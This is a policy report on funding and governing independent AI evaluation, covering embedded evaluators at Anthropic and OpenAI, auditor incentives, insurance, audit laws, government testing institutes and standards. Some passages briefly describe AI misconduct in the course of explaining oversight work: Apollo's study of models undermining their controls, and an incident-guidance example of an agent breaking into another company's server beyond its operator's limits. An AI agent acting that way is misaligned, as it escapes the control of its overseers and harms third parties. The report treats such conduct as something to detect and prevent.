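On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to give teams of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether a firm keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

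Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

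Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's October study of Anthropic's research. Other evaluators also start with weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
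- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

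Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing power and workspace. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

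thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. This helps readers judge how much is missing, but an evaluator's statement that it could not examine something is a poor substitute for the evidence.

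Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the pledge.

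Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns less from interviews if staff think speaking freely could get them fired.

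Both companies have let outsiders see things that almost no outsider had seen before, though no law required it. But each company wrote the most important terms or could refuse them. A funder paying an embedded team's salaries can ask to see the agreement before sending money, and can insist that the team be free to tell the public what it asked for and did not get.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

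Paid auditing could supply many more testers than donations can, but an auditor who finds fault may lose the client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bond sellers could effectively shop around for the credit rating they wanted.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). Large industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

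For two years, the researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, several things changed:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These were the back-checks.
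4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the rest.

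Because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system, this is strong evidence that letting firms choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the results. It is less clear which change had the largest effect, so an AI programme that copied only central payment might achieve much less than Gujarat did.

AI testing also lacks some things that Gujarat had: a legal limit, instruments that could measure a chimney's output, and a regulator with the power to close plants. Two competent teams can test the same AI model and get different results because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A back-check can catch a made-up number in either field, but in AI it can't show which of two honestly reported results is right until evaluators agree on the method.

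### Insurers that built their own tests

Insurers have sometimes funded testing because accidents cost them money. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and often dangerous. Manufacturers soon paid it to test their products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later items matched the approved sample. The maker paid the tester, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but here insurers and building inspectors relied on the laboratory's label. A reputation for easy approvals would have made it worthless to the makers too.

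In car safety, both insurers and the government run tests. In 1979 the US government began publishing results for new cars from head-on crash tests at 35 miles an hour. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, added a test in 1995 in which only part of the car's front hits a barrier. In 2012 it introduced a harder version, in which a quarter of the car's width takes the impact. The first 11 cars it tested this way were all luxury or near-luxury models. Most such cars did well in the older tests, but only 3 of the 11 earned one of the institute's top two ratings in the new one.

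Carmakers had designed for the collisions that testers measured, much as AI developers train for popular benchmarks. A second, separately funded tester exposed this and gave carmakers a reason to strengthen the corners of their cars. The institute generally buys its cars from dealers, which avoids the problem the Bureau of Standards had with carefully chosen light bulbs.

Car insurers solve part of the public-goods problem by sharing the cost of a test that helps them all. Because car crashes are common, they can also see within a few years whether the test predicts real injuries, an advantage boiler insurers had too.

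### When insurance could regulate frontier AI

Insurers of frontier developers have few past catastrophes to learn from. Trout asks when buying insurance makes a firm more careful. Insurance normally makes a firm less careful, because someone else will pay for its losses, an effect called moral hazard. The insurer has to more than offset this by inspecting the firm, charging careful firms less, leaving the firm to bear part of each loss, or refusing cover.

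Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, but could pay only $20 billion. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance. It would save society an expected $50 million a year but save the firm only $10 million, so the firm wouldn't take it. If the law required insurance for the full $100 billion and the insurer charged the expected loss, the precaution would cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million, and the firm would take it. With only $20 billion of cover, the premium would fall by just $10 million, and the firm would again decline the precaution.

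Trout prefers an insurance mandate that is narrow but deep, covering catastrophes rather than everyday errors. He favours one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own, but he doesn't expect one to appear without government intervention. He would bar a developer from satisfying the mandate with a pure captive, an insurance company that the developer itself owns.

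A single insurer would keep the whole benefit of a better test, whereas one of ten competing insurers might lose most of it to the others. But if the single insurer were a mutual, it would belong to the developers it inspects, so it would work only if each developer feared paying for the others' accidents more than it disliked inspection.

The example also assumes that the insurer can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 2,000 risk, which no current AI evaluation can do. Trout recognises that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or reward firms for superficial compliance. He works for the company behind AIUC-1, although he says it did not fund his research. His proposal would create a well-funded customer for evaluation science, but the insurer would need some of that science before it could set a sensible price.

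### Laws that create customers for audits

An audit requirement such as the one in Illinois's SB 315 gives developers a reason to buy a test they might otherwise skip. That brings money into testing and may attract more organisations, but it doesn't provide a method for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

California began to regulate auditors before deciding what a good audit must contain. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit.

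A registry helps buyers find qualified auditors and may keep out frauds. But if no method exists to test for a particular danger, a registered auditor has to invent one or check something easier, such as whether the developer filled in its paperwork. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess themselves only to satisfy a law. An auditor that wants repeat business has little reason to suggest that a developer do more than the minimum.

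Public bodies have started to develop common testing methods. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published guidance for third-party evaluators on choosing a test, designing its protocol and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guidance builds on earlier work by NIST. Audit laws depend on common methods like these, but no single auditing firm would recover the cost of writing them.

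The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates weaker demand. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a firm that breaks its promise risks only its reputation.

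The accord still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking its new assessments to the accord. But a company can arguably keep the promise with one short, narrow assessment by an evaluator it picked. A law could require more, if lawmakers can describe what else they want.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body to act as an intermediary between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and support them with fees from developers who opt in. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would no longer choose their own. This would address much of the state legislators' complaint about conflicts of interest.

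The proposal includes two of the changes that Duflo and colleagues made in Gujarat, neutral assignment and central payment. A clearinghouse would also need something like their back-checks. It could sometimes send evaluators a model with a flaw that researchers had planted. If a careful evaluator finds such a flaw 90% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, then over five trials the careful evaluator would have about a 92% chance of catching at least four, and the careless one about 9%. The trials would cost money, and someone would have to make sure that nobody released the flawed models by mistake.

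The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the scheme. A developer with good results gains by joining, because buyers and insurers will believe a clearinghouse audit. But developers can stay out if they expect bad results or hope to use the methods that members' fees fund. The fee would probably work only if government purchasers, insurers or a law treated developers outside the scheme less favourably.

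Neutral assignment is also hard when few evaluators are qualified. In Gujarat, every auditor in the pool could measure smoke. But if only two teams can test for attempts to undermine a developer's controls, and one of them recently worked for that developer, the clearinghouse has only one team left to assign. At first, it would do better to assign routine audits and fund the training of more specialists.

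A clearinghouse also would not automatically have access to models. A developer could accept the assigned auditor and then refuse to show it the training records, unless the membership agreement or a law required it to share them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent of politicians. It treats this as a reason to use private auditors under federal oversight, but the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, so its design would have to limit political influence over who gets accredited and assigned.

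Even so, the proposal addresses a problem that grants to individual evaluators do not. A foundation can test the idea without waiting for Congress. It could persuade two or three developers to pay into a common account, let a neutral panel choose the auditors for a year, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

### Matching the tester to the test

The table is organized by what a test requires. If more than one row applies, the test may need more than one tester, as the biological examples did.

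| If the test … | Start with | Before paying, insist on |
|---|---|---|
| needs classified information or could itself reveal dangerous instructions | A government institute | Secure handling, and a public summary where possible |
| needs deep access during training, and outsiders would bear the harm | A nonprofit evaluator working inside the developer | A right to publish findings and describe any limits on access |
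| covers a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure | Several nonprofits or universities | Publication of methods, including failures |
| applies a settled method to many developers | Accredited auditors that a neutral body assigns and pays | Repeat tests by a second team |
| concerns frequent losses that insurers pay for | A joint insurers' laboratory, or a certifier that insurers trust | Test samples bought on the open market |
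| measures errors that customers notice and pay for | The developer or its customer, with its own money | No public subsidy without a public method |
| is urgent, and only the developer can run it in time | The developer | Records that let an outsider check the result afterwards |

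## Building a government testing institute and keeping it independent

A government usually has to run any test that needs classified information or could itself reveal how to make a weapon. Britain and the United States each founded a testing institute in 2023. By late 2026 the British one, AISI, had a growing budget and close links to the rest of government, while the American one, CAISI, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI is much smaller, but money explains only part of the difference.

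### Legal basis

Neither institute was established by statute. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and ministers could rename or close it without asking Parliament. CAISI is part of NIST, and Congress has never formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

A government can set up a testing institute quickly without passing a law, but the institute is then exposed when the government changes. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and officials told MeriTalk that dropping "safety" reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses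 President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

Renaming an institute does little harm if the same people continue the same work, but losing directors does more. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

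Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to put the centre into law so that each new administration doesn't start again. His bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Under the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026):

- the centre would stay within NIST, under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation;
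- developers would decide for themselves whether to sign testing agreements;
- the director would have no power to regulate;
- the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Closing the centre would then take another act of Congress, although a later Congress could still withhold its funding. But the bill sets no conditions for dismissing the director, so it would not have protected Burns.

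The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the bills in Obernolte's AI package had reached the House floor, and he hoped to combine them for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November he still hoped to get his AI legislation through before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). At the start of December there was no sign of a floor vote. The bill lapses unless both the House and Senate pass it by 3 January.

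The House Science Committee passed an earlier version of the bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (H.R. 9497, 2024), in September 2024 with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it never became law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so the idea could return under Democratic control. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu have a second bill, H.R. 8516, which would also establish the centre in law, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

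### Budgets

Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISSI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. Transformer counts $15 million for CAISSI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress.

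AISI's budget also changed between years. The spending plans that DSIT (2025) published give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. At the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* implies, the possible ratios are:

| AISI's budget | Against $15m, with the loan | Against $10m, without it |
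|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025/26), about $89m | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| £60m (2026/27), about $81m | 5.4 | 8.1 |

The two published figures are therefore consistent if Transformer used AISI's 2025/26 budget and the Associated Press used the following year's. Counting the loan gives a better idea of what CAISSI can spend now, but the loan covers only two years, so the figure without it is a better guide to what CAISSI can promise new staff.

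DSIT intended the £60 million a year to maintain AISI's current operations, but with inflation at 2%, that sum would buy about 16% less in 2029/30 than £66 million did in 2025/26. The October 2026 Budget reversed the decline by adding £120 million. Neither HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) nor Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives the period this money covers, though the Treasury document spreads another institute's extra money over three years. Over three years, the addition would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. Over one year, it would raise the budget to £180 million before a return to £60 million, which would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

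CAISSI received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, and H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte told a hearing the centre will need "closer to $100 million a year". His bill stops at $20 million because a House procedural rule keeps it under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. Any authorised sum is only a limit, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

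The two budget figures also cover different duties. The $100 million first appeared in Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have the centre license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. H.R. 9363 leaves out that role, so its 80% smaller budget is not directly comparable.

Industry has asked for both institutes to grow. OpenAI urged US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The British trade association techUK requested an increase for AISI, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls that increase "a welcome win". As the five-firm model suggests, such requests are weak evidence of a real shortage.

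### Pay and hiring

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISSI to recruit them for "tours of duty". H.R. 9363 would exempt up to 15 of the centre's technical experts from the usual federal pay rules and let it pay them up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. If all 15 earned the maximum, they would cost about $4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of a $20 million budget.

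METR has six people inside Anthropic alone, so a limit of fifteen would allow only two teams of that size. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, but withdrew that amendment too.

AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but well below what developers pay. In the summer of 2026 it had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, its American counterpart. Low pay had not kept good people out of CAISI, though. Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Such people may accept a pay cut to do work they think is important, but they are less likely to do so if the White House can dismiss their director within a week or prevent them from publishing.

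Hiring developers' staff for fixed terms brings in people who know how the newest models work, but a tester who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it. The institute could bar staff from testing a former employer's models for a year or two, and ask them to declare any job talks with a developer. Because there are so few specialists, the bar would sometimes keep the best-qualified person off a test. It would still be better than excluding everyone who has worked for a developer, since hardly anyone else has trained a frontier model.

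### Access to models

Both institutes depend on developers for access to their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model may refuse to help with a nerve agent only because of a safeguard that someone could later remove, so testing it without the safeguard shows what the model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work takes place in classified settings, which few nonprofits could arrange.

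In June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). This is much longer than the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Whether a model qualifies depends on classified cybersecurity benchmarks. The order rules out any compulsory licence, so a developer can decline without penalty.

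H.R. 9363 would encourage developers to take part by limiting the disclosure and use of information they provide. The centre could not make it public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections would probably give testers access to more models. But if a developer's own records showed that a model was dangerous, the centre could tell other officials, who could do little with the information except ask the developer to fix the model. A narrower protection would keep trade secrets safe while letting regulators act on evidence of serious danger.

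AISI also tests models before release, and seems to have used its access more effectively. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISSI's predecessor found. However, developers choose what goes into a system card, and findings from classified tests would not appear in one.

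In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what government testing is for if developers also hire their own evaluators. More developers will soon do so, because the companies behind the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A state institute can add the most by running tests those auditors can't, such as classified ones, and by giving every developer's model the same test, which an auditor hired by one developer has little reason to do.

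### Computing power and free credits

Long tests of AI agents also use a lot of computing power. Suppose an institute runs 228 tasks six times each, as in METR's suite, and every attempt costs $100. Testing one model would then cost about $137,000, and testing 40 would cost $5.5 million, which is more than half of CAISSI's yearly appropriation. An institute on that budget will welcome offers from developers to waive their charges.

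The British government has promised AISI priority on its public supercomputers. AISI could use them to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It would still depend on developers for access to closed models, which normally run on the developers' own computers. A US bill to establish a National AI Research Resource would give American researchers shared computing power, but they would face the same limitation.

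Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how quickly a government can come to depend on AI developers. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits. If the lab receives all the credits, two-thirds of its nominal resources will come from two developers. The lab is separate from AISI and is meant to detect biological threats, not judge its donors' models. But a government that relies on a developer's credits for its biological defences may be slower to publish AISI's criticism of that developer.

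Credits are also worth less than cash. The lab can spend them only on their donors' models, even if a rival's would work better, and they cost the donor less than their face value when it has spare computing power. The government could reduce the risk by having donors commit the credits for a fixed period, whatever AISI reports. It could also set aside enough cash to replace a year's worth of credits. For AISI's own tests, paying list price would be even safer, and at the prices in the example above it would use a small part of the budget.

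### What to publish

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The next month its parent, NIST, launched a public leaderboard of AI performance, so a general shortage of staff to write up results can't fully explain the halt. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. CAISI still issued guidance on AI incidents in October, although the Associated Press describes it as having stopped publishing its research.

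An institute can do harm by publishing too much, for example by describing a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw. Delays and redactions deal with that. It is harder to guard against an institute selectively withholding results. Suppose it tests 100 models, 30 of which have serious flaws, and publishes reports on 56 of the 70 sound models and 15 of the 30 flawed ones. Of the 29 unpublished results, 15 are for flawed models. A hospital that knows a model was tested but its report was withheld should therefore put the chance of a serious flaw at about 52%. If the institute also keeps the list of tested models secret, the hospital can't tell a withheld report from a test that never took place.

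Publishing the list would therefore be a simple safeguard. The institute could name each model when a test begins, give a date for the report, and state who asked for any delay. H.R. 9363 does not require this. The director "may" publish an evaluation, and the consent rule is unclear on whether a score from a developer's unreleased model counts as information that the developer provided, which a developer with a bad score would claim it does.

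### What others can use

The tools and definitions that an institute gives away are public goods, and they can outlast the institute. AISI's best-known contribution is Inspect, test software that it released in May 2024 for anyone to copy, run and change. Inspect handles routine parts of an evaluation, such as sending tasks to a model, giving an agent an isolated computer to work on, and recording and scoring the results. In January 2026 METR moved its time-horizon measurements from its own software to Inspect, so it no longer has to maintain a complete system itself. Other testers can rerun an Inspect evaluation without rewriting it. If a future British government closed AISI, users would still have the code, but somebody would have to take over maintaining it.

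The American centre has mainly produced reports and guidance. In 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. In 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*) and worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

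Its October guidance may prove the most widely useful. Written by CAISSI with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, it sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the guidance's definition of an "SI control incident", which is roughly an event in which an AI agent takes significant action that nobody told it to take and that breaks its operator's limits. If an agent assigned to fix a program breaks into another company's server to find the answer, that is a control incident. It is not one if a malicious web page tricked the agent into the break-in, because actions that an attacker prompts count as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains. The guidance defines near misses separately.

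This definition supplies part of what an incident database needs, because developers can't compare their incident rates until they count the same things. Its wording also shows how much politics influences technical work. The guidance refers to the White House's 2025 "SI Action Plan", which NIST was still calling the AI Action Plan in May. Testers in other countries may reasonably hesitate to adopt a term that the next president could drop.

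### Whom to report to

CAISSI officially belongs to the Commerce Department. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics fear that officials will change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

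The second view has some force, because the centre had been independent mainly in that people ignored it. In 2026 the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and business leaders were among those with more influence.

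AISI is close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, but has no direct regulatory powers. These links probably help explain why other parts of government act on its findings, but they also make its independence depend on the goodwill of ministers. Ministers have so far had little reason to silence it.

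A tester can advise the people in charge without letting them edit its results. H.R. 9363 handles this fairly well. The director would have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, while publications would go through NIST's usual scientific review. An informal arrangement protects neither the director's access nor the scientific review, and outsiders can't find out who asked for a change to the results.

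### The battery additive of 1953

The US National Bureau of Standards went through a similar conflict in 1953. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold AD-X2, a powder made mostly of sodium and magnesium sulphates, which he claimed would revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau had tested such additives for decades without finding one that worked, and it found that AD-X2 didn't work either. The Post Office used the bureau's findings in a fraud case against Ritchie's mail-order business.

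Ritchie had many satisfied customers, and senators on the small business committee took up his cause. The customers may well have been sincere, because the instructions included recharging the battery, and a slow recharge can revive a neglected battery without any powder. Only a comparison with batteries recharged without the powder could show whether the powder itself helped. An uplift trial needs a group of volunteers without the model for the same reason.

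In March 1953 the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau's staff "discount entirely the play of the marketplace". Scientists across the country protested, and about 400 bureau employees reportedly threatened to leave. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April and reinstated him permanently in August. That autumn a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the bureau had done its work well and that the additive had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969.

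Astin had several advantages that CAISSI's directors have lacked. The bureau had already reported its results, so scientists could see what they were defending. Other laboratories could buy the powder and a few batteries and repeat the test. The academy did not answer to Weeks, and the bureau had built up half a century of goodwill. Burns lost his job before he could produce a finding, and he seems to have been dismissed over his former employer rather than a test result. Outsiders cannot repeat an unpublished test on an unreleased model. The law gave Astin no special protection, so publishing methods and results may protect a director better than a clause about dismissal, though legislatures should provide for both.

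### How strong the case against state testers is

The most serious objection to a government institute is political, and events in Washington since April 2026 support it. They show how fast an institute can lose its public role, though not that government testing must fail, since AISI has worked under both Conservative and Labour governments. A funder can limit the loss by making sure no essential method exists only inside one institute. Public copies of the software help, as do outside testers who know how to run the same evaluations. The international network of institutes also helps by sharing some of the work.

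Some tests have to be secret, because publishing questions about weapons would help people who want weapons. But faulty questions are harder to find in a secret test, as FrontierMath showed, and classified benchmarks could easily have as many as FrontierMath did. An institute could ask a second team with security clearance to check every question. It could also publish a harmless version of the test so that outsiders can at least criticise the method.

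Slow hiring does more damage in AI than in most fields. If recruiting a specialist and completing the security checks takes nine months, and the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every four months, that length will have grown nearly fivefold by the specialist's first day. Special pay rules don't shorten security checks, but borrowing already-cleared staff from other agencies would. H.R. 9363 would at least have the Commerce Secretary include any recommendations for such exchanges in a yearly report to Congress.

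Governments do use outdated tests, but so do nonprofits and developers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave, even when they book a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would not detect, for example, that it had read the customer's private email to find a password. A state institute has an advantage if its budget lasts long enough to keep replacing tests, but a disadvantage if officials must approve each change.

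On balance, the objections are better reasons to limit a government institute's jobs and put its rights in writing than to do without one. No other kind of tester can easily combine secret information about weapons with access to models whose safeguards have been removed.

### Signs that an institute is failing

A funder, legislator or journalist can check most of these from outside:

- *The top job stays empty.* A gap of a few months is normal. After six, ask who has turned the job down and why.
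- *Tests go on but reports stop.* Ask each year how many evaluations the institute began, finished and published, and who requested each delay.
- *Officials make decisions before the results arrive.* Compare the date of the institute's assessment with the date of the decision on release or export.
- *Developers never change anything.* Over several models, an institute with good access should be able to point to flaws that developers fixed because of its work.
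- *One developer could shut it down.* Ask how many of this year's tests it could still run if its largest supplier of free access or credits withdrew tomorrow.
- *Every leading model gets nearly full marks.* The tests are then too easy, and the institute should already have harder ones under way.
- *Nobody else uses its methods.* A busy office can still fail in this way, as the old Office of Weights and Measures did. Ask other testers which of the institute's tools they would miss.

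## Turning tested methods into technical standards

Outside testers are more likely to use an institute's methods if those methods become standards that anyone can follow. Writing a standard takes years, and most of the people who do it work for organisations with a stake in the result.

### From proposal to revision

Private committees write most industrial standards. Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standard-setting, trace the practice to engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. A committee that wanted to standardise the uplift trial would go through roughly these stages:

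| Stage | What happens | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A company, national standards body or government asks for a standard on uplift trials | Whoever makes the proposal |
| Drafting | A working group settles the number of volunteers, the practice time and the grading rules | The experts' employers |
| Comment | National bodies and the public send in objections | Those who comment, in staff time |
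| Consensus | The group answers the objections, and members usually vote | The employers again, plus the standards body's own staff |
| Publication | The standards body edits and issues the text | The standards body, from fees and sales |
| Conformity assessment | The developer or an outside certifier checks that a trial followed the text | The developer |
| Revision | The committee reopens the text when the method has moved on | The employers, if they are still interested |

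Consensus usually means more than a simple majority but less than unanimity, and the committee must try to resolve every objection. A determined minority can therefore delay a standard for a long time.

The European Union adds a stage after publication. When a standards body has written a "harmonised standard" at the European Commission's request, Commission staff check it against the law and, if it passes, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* explains that a firm can use another method, but then has to prove that its method satisfies the law.

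### Too few people or too many

Suppose it costs an employer $200,000 to lend a committee one engineer for a fifth of her time over three years, and a standard way of reporting uplift would be worth $150,000 to each of ten organisations. None of them would have a financial reason to send anyone.

Now suppose the details of a standard could favour one of five developers' models and earn that developer $10 million. If a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the people on the committee, it keeps adding people until the next one would raise its expected winnings by less than the $200,000 that person costs. Five equal firms would each stop at eight people. The committee would then have 40 members, costing their employers $8 million in total, and most of that money would go towards deciding which firm gets the $10 million.

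Real committees are less self-interested than this example, because many engineers care about getting the method right and a good chair can limit the manoeuvring. But the example shows why a funder can't judge a standards project by attendance. High attendance may mean that the standard would benefit particular parties, while a useful but dull standard may attract few people and need one paid editor.

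### Committees as a waiting game

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways for firms to agree on a standard. They can negotiate in a committee before committing themselves, or one firm can commit to its own version and hope the others follow.

Suppose two developers would both gain from a common uplift trial, but each prefers its own design. The firm whose design is chosen gains $20 million, and the other gains $10 million because it has to change its procedures. Each month without agreement costs each firm $1 million.

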